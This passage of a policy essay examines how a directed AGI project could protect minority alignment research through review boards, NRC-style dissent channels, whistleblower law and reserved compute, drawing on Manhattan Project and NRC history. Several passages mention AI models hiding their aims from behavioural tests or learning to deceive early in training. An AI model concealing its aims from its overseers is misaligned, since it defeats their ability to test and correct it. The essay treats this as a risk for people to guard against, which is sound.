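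Averages and joint statements also hide disagreement from the people being advised. During the Manhattan Project, a panel of four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which in turn advised the president on atomic energy. The physicists were not full members of the committee, and their recommendations were not binding. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, officials created the panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first or starting an arms race. Many scientists in the project rejected the panel's conclusion about using the bomb on Japan and sent their own appeals. Had the president seen only the panel's opinion, he could reasonably have thought the scientists agreed. The General Advisory Committee usually sought unanimity too, but in October 1949 it attached a separate opinion from each side. An AGI project could require separate opinions whenever a board divides,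 and could let staff scientists submit their own views alongside the board's.

### Rules that would protect a minority agenda

A review board's most important rule is the one that decides what happens when its members cannot agree. Suppose the chief scientist wants to close the interpretability programme, and the five-member board has three supporters of the chief scientist's favoured method and two members from other schools of thought. If the closure goes ahead unless a majority objects, the three supporters can let it through. If it needs four votes, the programme will probably survive, because the other two members can block the closure if both oppose it. The four-vote rule works well with a limit of three seats for any one school, which guarantees that at least two members come from elsewhere. Those two may still vote for closure, since a member who believes in formal proofs may have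 no more patience with interpretability than the chief scientist has.

Hastings-Woodhouse's reasoning supports requiring a supermajority to close a programme, since she reserves supermajorities for consequential decisions that are hard to undo. Closing a programme meets that test because the researchers leave for other work and newcomers would take months to learn what they knew. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who opposed the Super, made a related argument in the memorandum to Truman. He preferred a decision against the weapon partly because the country could reverse it more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed, and he wanted an early review. Similarly, keeping a small interpretability team for another year is easier to reverse than closing it.

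A government may be reluctant to let scientists overrule the head of its most important project. The Joint Chiefs' complaint about jurisdiction would arise again and be partly justified, because a board that controlled every research decision would become a second chief scientist. The board could then entrench its own research paradigm, and the body that appointed it would have no one else to ask for another opinion. Hastings-Woodhouse limits her board to technical safety for similar reasons.

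A right of appeal would avoid much of this difficulty. The Military Liaison Committee could not overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, but it could appeal to a higher authority over the Commission's failures to act as well as its actions. An AGI review board could have the same right. If two members objected to closing a programme, it would continue until the appointing body had read the leadership's reasons, the board's objections and a statement from the team. The appointing body might not follow every technical point, but it would learn that independent scientists disagreed with management, and it could ask both sides which experiment would settle the dispute. The right to appeal against inaction would matter even more, since a careful chief scientist can let a programme decline through neglect without ever closing it.

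If the board had 30 days to respond to an appeal and the appointing body another 30, closing a programme would take two months, or half a doubling at the pace of one doubling every four months. That delay is acceptable for a small research team but much less so for a decision about a dangerous model, so emergency powers to stop a training run should not depend on the same procedure. To prevent a failed programme from surviving through repeated appeals, each programme could have one appeal before its next agreed test and none if it failed that test.

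Board members would also need protection from the leadership. Under the 1946 Act, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Act set no such grounds for removing a member of the General Advisory Committee. An AGI project could give its reviewers fixed terms and make them hard to dismiss. In a secret project, leaders who controlled security clearances could remove a critic by withdrawing the critic's clearance, so an agency outside the project should control them. Reviewers who hope for a job in the project also have a reason to be agreeable. Borrowing reviewers from universities, as the National Science Foundation does with its rotators, would help.

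The project would also need someone to check what happened to the board's advice. The mediators in the Human Brain Project did not do this. A small permanent staff could record each recommendation, the leadership's reply and the result a year later. The General Advisory Committee considered hiring staff for this kind of work but decided against it, because its part-time members thought it wrong to set themselves up as an autonomous agency. A board meant to catch a chief scientist's mistakes should probably hire such staff and act more independently.

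### Outside scrutiny of AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already commissioned the outside evaluator METR to test their most advanced models, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it, ANI reported. At the end of that month, both companies signed a White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

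As the two agencies described them, neither the pledge nor the accord gives outsiders a say over research direction. An evaluator inside a company may discover that a model hides its aims, and the company may then delay the release. Nothing requires the evaluator to ask whether the company had given too few resources to the team that could have found the problem a year earlier. An auditor can check whether staff followed the company's safety procedures, but a company can follow them while funding only one approach to alignment. The board committee could ask about rival approaches, although it would depend on management for most of its information, as the governors of a directed project would.

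Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team comes closer to reviewing methods. It uses experiments to try to show how the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for a directed project. The team can expose a weakness in the favoured method, but it works for the company it criticises, and finding a flaw does not give anyone the compute to develop an alternative.

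Embedded evaluators could take on some of this work without much new administrative structure, since they will already know the staff and have security clearance or its commercial equivalent. A government that brought these companies into a directed project could ask the evaluators to report each quarter on how much compute each alignment approach received and which proposals the leadership had rejected. The chief scientist could fairly object if the evaluators also decided which approach deserved more compute, since people who are good at testing models are not necessarily good at choosing research.

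## Protected dissent

Evaluators embedded in a project can report only what they see or what somebody tells them. The first person to notice that a neglected method would have caught a problem is usually a researcher on the project, who may be punished for saying so. Protected dissent gives that researcher a formal way to object and some protection from retaliation.

Channels for dissent differ in what they require of the leadership. A reporting channel ensures that senior people hear about a disagreement but gives them little duty to respond. A resolution channel commits the organisation to investigating the objection and deciding on it. Hastings-Woodhouse, who draws this distinction, recommends a resolution channel for a directed AGI project because agencies whose disputes are technical generally use one. Legal protection against retaliation gives employees a remedy if their employer punishes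 them, but it does not require anyone to consider whether they were right.

### An objection at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. It created its Differing Professional Opinions process around 1976, apparently because some employees had been raising technical concerns in public, according to the NRC's history of its safety culture. Staff can use the process to contest a position the agency has already adopted. If the position is still in draft, they use a related procedure called non-concurrence.

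In October 2008 an NRC employee objected to how the agency was closing a long-running safety issue about debris that could block reactors' emergency cooling systems. According to the NRC's list of case documents, its dissent programme accepted the objection the same day. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (2008), a memorandum of 4 November, Eric Leeds, the head of the reactor office, appointed three reviewers. The employee later appealed. The appeal papers that the NRC (2010) released include a memorandum to the agency's executive director dated 15 July 2009, nine months after the objection.

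The NRC (2023) later rewrote the rules and set a target for each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Programme manager and director of enforcement | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | Objector and decision-maker | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | Programme manager, director of enforcement, decision-maker and objector | 10 |
| Panel's report | Normally three reviewers | 75 |
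| Decision | Head of the office that issued the contested document | 30 |
| Time allowed for filing an appeal | Objector | 15 |
| Appeal | Executive director, or the commissioners for offices that report to them | 77 |

The process takes 135 business days to reach a decision and 227, or nearly 11 months, with an appeal. If AI task length doubles every four months, it would double between two and three times before an appeal ends.

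The objector has to identify the document that set out the agency's position, explain why that position is wrong, describe what could happen if nothing changes and propose an alternative. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and normally they must first have discussed it with the managers concerned. An alignment researcher could meet most of these requirements when objecting to a decision to rely on behavioural tests. A slow decline in a team's compute would be harder to contest, because there might be no document to object to.

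The objector can suggest panel members, and the panel normally includes one of them. The chair usually comes from another office and can never be the objector's immediate supervisor or that supervisor's boss. Where possible, the agency excludes anyone who helped write the contested position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the objector before it starts, which makes it difficult for the panel to answer a weaker version of the complaint. The panel ignores the objector's motives and qualifications. This rule would be useful in an AGI project, where supporters of the favoured method could otherwise dismiss an objection as a bid for resources.

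The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) responds to each point in a complaint about an inspection. For example, the objector had said that the inspectors failed to record who had identified a problem in one department. The panel read the relevant section, concluded that the plant's operator had identified it, and called the claim unsubstantiated. This is useful because a reader who disagrees can check the same passage. The General Advisory Committee's separate opinions on the hydrogen bomb were useful for the same reason.

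### The surrogate

An objector who fears exposure can give an unsigned submission to a manager, or to the official who runs the programme, if that person agrees to act as a surrogate. The surrogate files the objection and passes questions and answers between the panel and the objector, so the panel can ask for more evidence. The agency tries to remove identifying details from anything it publishes. The process does not cover fully anonymous submissions, whose authors the panel could not question.

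Hastings-Woodhouse recommends offering a surrogate in an AGI project because fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using other channels. Even with a surrogate, a freedom of information request might expose an NRC objector, and in a small team the argument may reveal who made it. If four people work on a project's interpretability tools, colleagues will soon work out who wrote an unsigned complaint about those tools. A surrogate could file a joint objection from several teams, or wait until more than one person had raised the same concern, although waiting could be dangerous if the problem were urgent.

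### Who makes the decision

The panel's conclusions are not binding. The head of the office that issued the contested document normally makes the decision, so the person judging the complaint may have already approved the position. For example, when NRC staff contested the agency's permission for the Palo Verde nuclear plant to run for up to 62 days with only one emergency diesel generator available, the director of the reactor office made the final decision, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making*. The advocacy group also complained that the objectors could nominate only one member of a panel of at least three, so their side could never have a majority. That objection is weak if the other members are impartial, but the panel's independence matters less when the office under challenge makes the final decision.

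Appeals go above that office to the executive director or the commissioners, who do not have to appoint a new panel. No further appeal is possible within the process. Contractors can file an objection but cannot appeal, which would be a serious gap in an AGI project like the one MacAskill describes, where a contracted company would employ most of the researchers. Whatever the outcome, objectors must still carry out the work assigned to them under the policy they opposed.

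If an AGI project copied these rules unchanged, the chief scientist would rule on objections to their own research agenda. The appointing body could avoid this by sending the panel's report straight to the review board, or by deciding such cases itself. Members of the internal audit team might make good panellists, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, provided the chief scientist does not control their careers.

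### How many cases, and how many changed anything

Staff rarely use the process. The NRC (2006) reported that it accepted nine cases between May 2004, when it revised the programme, and the end of 2005. The NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004, which leaves only about 19 for the following nine years. It reported that 24 cases had been decided, but not how many of those decisions favoured the objector. Later counts are in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

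| Year | Differing professional opinions | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |
| 2018, to the end of August | 4 | 4 |

The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year. A low number of formal dissents might mean that colleagues settle most disputes informally, or that people are afraid to file. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, reported wide agreement among interviewees that the number of cases could rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so did not measure success.

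The NRC does not appear to publish the share of cases that change a decision. Both cases it had closed by the end of 2005 led to some improvement. After one, the agency planned to improve how it assesses mock attacks on nuclear plants by considering the guards' weaknesses as well as whether they had protected their targets. In the other, the panel thought the staff's technical review of a plant had been appropriate, but it recommended a further inspection and changes to how the agency rates the significance of problems. Two cases are too few to estimate that share, but they suggest that counting only reversals would miss part of the benefit, since an objector can be wrong about a decision and still expose a weakness in the procedure.

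Harrison's interviewees also agreed that the agency would keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to put their views on record and receive an answer. That is a reasonable justification for an agency that regulates reactors run by others. A directed AGI project would also need dissent to be able to change decisions, because no rival could try an approach the project had rejected.

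### Fear of reprisal

According to an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, agency staff reviewed the programme in 1987, 1989 and 1994, and each time found that employees' opinion of it had generally not improved, because employees feared reprisals.

In survey results the NRC published in 2014, 15% of employees were unwilling to use the process. 18% worried that using it could harm their career and 46% were unsure whether it would, leaving about a third who were confident that it would not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* gives 15% as the share who *would* use the process, probably a misreading of the same result.

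People who had used the process were more positive. The NRC surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine felt that management had heard them, eight said they were treated fairly, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. But the survey left out everyone who had resigned or retired, and they may have had more to complain about.

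A second survey, in 2016, seemed to show the opposite. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an unredacted page, which Lochbaum had obtained, showing that every respondent had experienced negative consequences after filing. According to Utility Dive, these included exclusion from work activities and being passed over for advancement. But every answer on the page was either 0% or 100%, so, as Lochbaum pointed out, there may have been only one respondent. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the agency, but he also said that more than one objector had privately told him of similar experiences.

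The broader figures he quoted are better evidence. In a 2015 survey, 68% of NRC employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Renée Pedersen, who had run the programme for years and wrote the study, found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. Staff filed 67 formal objections of both kinds between 2015 and 2017. If all five reports came from those objectors, roughly one filing in 13 led to a report of reprisal, though some people who suffered reprisals will not have reported them.

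Fear of retaliation seems more common than documented retaliation, and fear alone is enough to stop staff from raising objections through the channel. Harrison adds that some staff avoid it because they doubt it will lead to a sensible decision, and promising them protection would not change their minds. Fear and doubt would both be stronger in an AGI project whose staff had no rival to move to, especially if they had seen earlier objections sent back to the people who made the disputed decisions.

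### The faster process of 2026

Congress, the White House and some advocates of nuclear power wanted the NRC to spend less time on internal disagreements. A Nuclear Innovation Alliance workshop report (October 2025) asked that staff be able to express differing views without using disproportionate resources. In March 2026 the agency cut its target for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Executive director Mike King said past cases had moved slowly and many had little to do with safety (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026).

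Reviewers now work on a case full time instead of fitting it around their other duties, and the agency will not re-examine issues it has already settled. Staff also rank objections by safety significance to decide how much effort each receives. Two trials of the related non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days, down from 59. King expects no loss of thoroughness, but two trials cannot establish that.

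Fast decisions would be valuable in AI. At the four-month pace, a 21-day decision takes about a quarter of a doubling, whereas the old target took more than one and a half. Ranking objections by safety significance would transfer less well. An NRC reviewer can estimate what happens if a backup generator fails, because engineers mostly agree on how reactors work. If an alignment researcher objects that behavioural tests will miss hidden aims, the importance of that objection depends on the question in dispute. A screener who trusts behavioural tests would rank it low and give it the least attention. A project could have two reviewers from different schools of thought score each objection and use the higher score.

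### Dissent at other agencies

The State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971, lets diplomats send an objection to senior officials outside their normal chain of command and entitles them to a reply. No panel investigates whether the objection is correct. This suits foreign policy, where the secretary of state may have weighed the same facts differently. In 2017 about 1,000 officials used the channel to oppose President Trump's travel restrictions on several mostly Muslim countries, and the White House press secretary responded that they should support the programme or leave.

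NASA's reforms followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after engineers had failed to get managers to seek images of possible damage to the wing. Engineers there can now take a formal dissent up through each level of management to the agency's administrator. Harrison notes that NASA also separates authority over programmes from technical authority, so an engineer can appeal to someone who is not responsible for the launch date. An AGI project could apply the same principle by having someone other than the person who promised the next model judge the alignment evidence. Harrison also reports that the Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible, and that its decision-makers must explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation.

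In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticising its leadership, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency did the same to staff who signed a similar letter in August. Both agencies also had internal procedures for raising concerns, but colleagues who saw this happen would have had reason to doubt them. A rule against retaliation protects employees only as long as the people in charge choose to follow it, unless someone outside the agency can enforce it.

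### Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb became one of the charges against him, but the government could withdraw his access to secrets without having to punish him for his opinion. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard the case the following spring. The Commission's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see because they had no clearance.

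The board considered Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June 1954 the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The dissenter, Henry Smyth, had also opposed the crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The majority cited Oppenheimer's character and his associations with communists, not his advice about the hydrogen bomb.

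It is hard to say how much Oppenheimer's technical advice contributed to the loss of his clearance. He had lied to security officers during the war, which any board would have taken seriously, but most of the facts were years old and the government had cleared him before despite them. A rule against retaliation for technical advice would have done little for him, because the official reasons were different and he would have had to prove a hidden motive from files his lawyers could not read. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US energy secretary vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

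Security clearance decisions are still hard to contest. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but complaints go mainly to inspectors general rather than to ordinary courts. An objector in a secret AGI project should therefore keep access until a body outside the project has reviewed any proposed revocation, unless there is evidence of espionage or sabotage.

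### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

A project worried about reprisals might assign someone to argue against the favoured approach, since nobody would blame a colleague for doing an assigned job. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared discussion groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which an appointed devil's advocate argued for the same view. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking. Listening to a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the position they already held.

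This may be because people feel they have already considered the alternative once someone has been assigned to argue for it. The experiments involved short discussions among people with no stake in the outcome, so they cannot show what would happen among researchers who have spent years on a method. An appointed critic could still be useful for finding errors in a safety case, where the flaw is visible to anyone who looks. For a dispute between alignment paradigms, the project would do better to hire and keep people who believe in the alternative.

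### What the law protects

US law protects federal employees who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles their complaints, has called it "untested" whether this protection covers statements made through a dissent channel. A 2013 law, later made permanent, gave government contractors similar protection. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the legislation for both groups explicitly name dissent channels.

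California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. It covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must, among other criteria, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, but the Act does not require an independent panel to examine the employee's argument.

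In the European Union, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, though an employee would need a breach to report. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report legal violations, security weaknesses and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. It would give employees nationwide a remedy that now depends on their state and employer.

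In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements that had discouraged them from criticising the company, after an outcry over clauses that put their vested equity at risk. That year Anthropic promised in its scaling policy to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules do much more for an employee who sees the company break a promise than for one who thinks it is keeping its promises but has chosen the wrong research.

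Suppose a directed project cuts its interpretability team from 5% of compute to 1%. A researcher believes this makes a future model more likely to hide its aims from the project's tests. She may be right, but the danger is not specific, because she cannot say which model will fail, when, or what harm it will do. She has no failed test as evidence, because the team no longer has the compute to run the tests. She also cannot prove that the danger is substantial, because experts disagree widely about the risks of AI, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes.

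The federal statute also generally excludes a communication about policy decisions that officials lawfully make at their discretion, unless the employee reasonably believes that it reveals one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. Allocating compute among research programmes is within a chief scientist's discretion. The researcher could allege gross mismanagement, but she would have to show much more than a bad choice of method.

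Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. The researcher would probably meet that test, but so would many others. Most alignment researchers sincerely believe that their own approach reduces risk, so a team leader who lost a budget dispute could claim protection for almost any complaint. If the protection covered disclosures to the press, the project could fairly object on security grounds. The broad test seems safer for disclosures to the appointing body, the review board or an inspector general, who could all hold the necessary clearances. The narrower test could still apply to disclosures to anyone else.

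### Information and compute

The researcher in this example could use a resolution channel without proving any danger. She could obtain the allocation records, require the leadership to explain the cut in writing, and give her account to people who would otherwise see only a report that the main approach had met its targets. The appointing body could then question the chief scientist about a decision it had not known of. If several teams filed similar objections, it might also notice a pattern that no single team could see.

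The channel could not give her back the 4% of compute. An NRC panel usually reviews an existing document, inspection or calculation, and three competent people can tell whether it contains a mistake. A panel reviewing her objection would have small-scale results that neither side accepts as decisive. It could recommend an experiment on the largest model, but the chief scientist would decide whether to run it, and could answer that the panel had heard the case and the matter was closed. Under a rule like the NRC's, she could not file again without significant new information, which she could get only with the missing compute.

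Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and would let anyone on a technical team who suspected an extreme and imminent risk halt a training run through a single designated contact, much as a worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. A junior researcher could therefore interrupt the chief scientist's largest project for an hour on her own authority. She could not use this power to start an experiment of her own, and if she abused it by stopping a run because her team had lost its budget, she would lose the trust of the people she needed to persuade.

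## Funding and compute reserved for minority agendas

A reserved share is a part of the budget or compute that the chief scientist cannot reassign. It would let a researcher whose team has lost most of its compute run an experiment without first persuading the leadership, whereas a dissent channel would only let the researcher recommend it.

Competent researchers who share all their results can drop the better of two methods after some bad luck and never go back to it, so the case for a reserved share does not depend on the chief scientist being stubborn or self-interested.

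### How researchers lock in the worse method

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) explored this problem with a computer model that two economists had suggested. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, everyone who thinks the new method is probably better tries it a set number of times, and everyone else uses the old one. All of them then revise their confidence in the new method using their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone's confidence falls below 50%, nobody tries the new method again, so the group cannot discover its mistake if the new method is in fact better.

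Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one works 55% of the time, and the group drops the new method if it succeeds in fewer than half of its trials. The chance of wrongly dropping it is about 26% after 10 trials, about 13% after 100, and below 0.1% after 1,000. But few projects could run 1,000 large experiments on a method that looked no better than the old one.

Prior confidence also matters. If researchers think the new method's true success rate is either 55% or 45%, and it succeeds in four of ten trials, someone who started out 55% confident in the higher rate would drop to 45% and give up. Someone who started out 80% confident would still be 73% confident and would carry on. A few researchers with high initial confidence can therefore keep work on a good idea going through a run of poor results.

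Separate teams can also keep a good method from being dropped. If four teams run 10 trials each and pool their results, there is about a 21% chance that they all drop the better method. If each team looks only at its own results, that chance falls to about 0.5%. However, isolating teams also protects bad ideas. If the new method worked only 45% of the time, at least one of the four isolated teams would continue with it in 94% of cases, compared with 32% if they pooled their results.

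Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations. Groups whose members knew less about one another's results were more often right but took longer to agree. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and nearly equal methods (Zollman had set their success rates at 50% and 50.1%). Otherwise, it just delayed agreement. Alignment research in a directed AGI project could well be a hard case, because there would be few teams and few experiments on the largest models. But if a single experiment could settle which method was better, a large reserve would be wasteful.

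The standard historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Wu and O'Connor's *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) recounts how an influential 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, which left acid as the accepted cause of ulcers. The study was flawed, but nobody overturned its conclusion until the 1980s. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines whether that study was the main reason researchers abandoned the bacterial theory, so the case is safer as an illustration than as proof.

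### Why money is a better remedy than stubbornness

Transient diversity means pursuing several approaches until there is enough evidence to tell them apart. Wu and O'Connor compared the ways of producing it that researchers have found in models like Zollman's. Some work in the models but would be foolish as policy. Mild confirmation bias can help a group, but too much splits it into camps that never agree, and limiting communication withholds data from people who need it. Wu and O'Connor saw more promise in having funders coordinate research, bringing in a wider range of people, and requiring companies to share their findings.

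Wu and O'Connor propose giving most of the money to the most promising approaches and smaller amounts to less promising ones. This resembles a sensible strategy for playing several slot machines with unknown odds, which is to play the best one most of the time and occasionally try the others. Some laboratories cannot easily change direction because of their equipment and training, so Wu and O'Connor suggest protecting those on unpopular paths with long-term grants. They would also compensate the researchers, who are less likely to make a discovery that earns them credit. In an AGI project, this could mean promoting people for a well-run experiment that showed their own method did not work.

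Coordinating research is difficult in most sciences because researchers choose their own topics and money comes from many sources. It would be much easier in a directed AGI project, which has one budget and can assign people to topics.

The models also assume that researchers can count successes, whereas real scientists often disagree about what a result shows, as the schools of alignment research do. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries for some of these cases. They also point out that a method that is clearly inferior today can be worth pursuing because it may lead to a better one. For example, an interpretability tool that finds nothing useful in current AI models might be a necessary step towards a useful one.

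The experimental evidence is mixed. Wu and O'Connor describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built on one another's inventions. Teams whose members all saw every invention failed to reach the most advanced technologies, and less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups generally solved problems less well.

### What a reserve is worth

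Suppose a project's favoured paradigm has a 70% chance of solving alignment, and each of three alternatives has a 15% chance if it gets enough compute to test its method at a workable scale. Assume for now that the four succeed or fail independently, that one success is enough, and that the project recognises success when it happens.

The chance that all four fail is 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 18%. So the chance that at least one works is about 82%, compared with 70% for the favoured paradigm alone.

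The reserve takes compute away from the favoured paradigm, which may reduce its chances. With all three alternatives funded, the project breaks even if the favoured paradigm's odds fall from 70% to about 51%, because the chance that every paradigm fails is then 0.49 × 0.61, or roughly 0.30, the same as without the reserve. The reserve is worth having unless it lowers the favoured paradigm's odds by about 19 percentage points or more.

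A modest reserve seems unlikely to reduce the favoured paradigm's chance of success from 70% to 51%. If each of three alternatives needs 5% of the project's compute, the favoured paradigm keeps 85%. If the project's total compute doubles every year, 85% of it is what the whole project had less than three months earlier. A three-month delay could matter a lot in a race with another country, but it would have to do great damage to lower the chance of success that far.

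The favoured paradigm's supporters would probably dispute the 15% chance of success given to each alternative. If each has only a 2% chance, three of them raise the total chance of success from 70% to just under 72%, and the reserve no longer raises it if funding them lowers the favoured paradigm's own chance to 68%. Even at 15% each, a chief scientist who is 95% sure of the favoured paradigm would expect three alternatives to add only about two points, while one who is 40% sure would expect them to add 23. The people most certain of the favoured paradigm will therefore see the least reason for a reserve, and since they may be wrong about its odds, they should not be the only ones to set the reserve's size.

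Each additional alternative helps less than the one before. In the original example, the first adds 4.5 points, the second 3.8, the third 3.3 and a fourth would add 2.8. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied parallel development projects in the 1950s and concluded that the benefit of another attempt fell quickly after three or four. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes their work.

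### Approaches that fail together

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. A single condition, such as models learning to deceive early in training, might defeat all four approaches. The table keeps each approach's overall odds at 70% or 15% but varies the chance of such a condition.

| Chance that one condition defeats every approach | Chance that at least one approach works | Gain from the reserve | Favoured odds at which the reserve stops paying |
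|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 12 points | 51% |
| 10% | 78% | 8 points | 55% |
| 20% | 75% | 5 points | 61% |
| 30% | 70% | None | 70% |

In the last row, the alternatives all fail whenever the favoured paradigm does, so they are useless even though each still has a 15% chance of working.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks at how far this might be true of real alignment methods by considering seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique could fail. The conditions include early deception, a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tasks whose answers are about as hard to check as to produce.

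Three of the techniques take relatively few resources to add to current training methods. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings based on written principles, or under the supervision of a weaker model. Dung and Mai concluded that these three share almost all their failure conditions. A project that favoured one of them and reserved compute for the other two would gain very little protection from doing so.

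Dung and Mai found fewer weaknesses in two approaches that would probably produce less capable AI for the same effort, at least for some time. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems and a new system learns from the combined result. Private companies are unlikely to accept less capable AI while they compete, but Dung and Mai think a well-funded public project could be better placed to do so.

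They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change, and often preferring a less reliable technique to a more reliable one if the less reliable one fails for different reasons. Their analysis is based on reasoning, not experiments, and they describe it as exploratory and uncertain. Still, whoever allocates the reserve can usefully ask of each proposal what would have to go wrong for both it and the favoured method to fail.

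### Success that nobody recognises

The 82% figure also assumes that the project notices when an approach has worked. If it recognises a successful alternative only half the time, perhaps because its tests measure behaviour and the alternative produces another kind of evidence, the figure falls to about 76%.

The project also has to notice when the favoured paradigm has failed. If its leaders mistake failure for success half the time, they will not look for an alternative in those cases. The two errors together reduce the gain from 12 points to about three. A project could spend 15% of its compute on three excellent teams and still lose most of the benefit if supporters of the favoured approach judge the results.

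Each team could state in advance what result would count as success, and what result from the favoured approach would count as failure. The project could also have its teams examine the same model separately. Wu and O'Connor describe how four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole, worked in isolation with different methods before comparing their pictures. The pictures were similar, which made them more trustworthy. If an interpretability team and a behavioural testing team examined a model separately and disagreed, that would be a reason to delay using the model, even if nobody yet knew which team was right.

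### How Los Alamos kept implosion alive

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a backup rescuing a directed project. It had enormous resources and little time, and its leaders did not know which methods would work. In 1942 one of them, James Conant, argued against dropping any of the candidate methods for separating uranium, because "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

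The Los Alamos laboratory applied the same principle to the bomb itself. Its favoured design was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. The design built on years of experience with artillery, and the scientists thought it would work with both uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer also assigned a small group to implosion, which uses conventional explosives to crush a plutonium core from all sides. According to Lenfle, a third, even smaller group worked on the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

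Implosion was a minority agenda in most respects. Deke Parsons gave it a low priority, and Seth Neddermeyer carried out the early tests in relative obscurity, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. Neddermeyer struggled to make the core collapse evenly. Because the programme still existed, the mathematician John von Neumann could visit it late in 1943, and he suggested that a much faster implosion would solve the problem.

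In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. It underwent spontaneous fission, in which atoms split without any trigger, at five times the rate of the earlier samples. In a gun-type bomb, the chain reaction would start before the two pieces of plutonium had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists had confirmed the result and abandoned the plutonium gun. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. In July 1945 the project successfully tested an implosion bomb.

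The small implosion group had not solved the problem by the summer of 1944, and some scientists still doubted that its method would work. But the group had produced findings, some trained people and a list of the difficulties, so the laboratory did not have to start from nothing. This is probably the most that a small reserve can do, and it may be enough if the project can expand the programme quickly. Oppenheimer's authority to move almost everyone at once was an advantage of having one strong leader.

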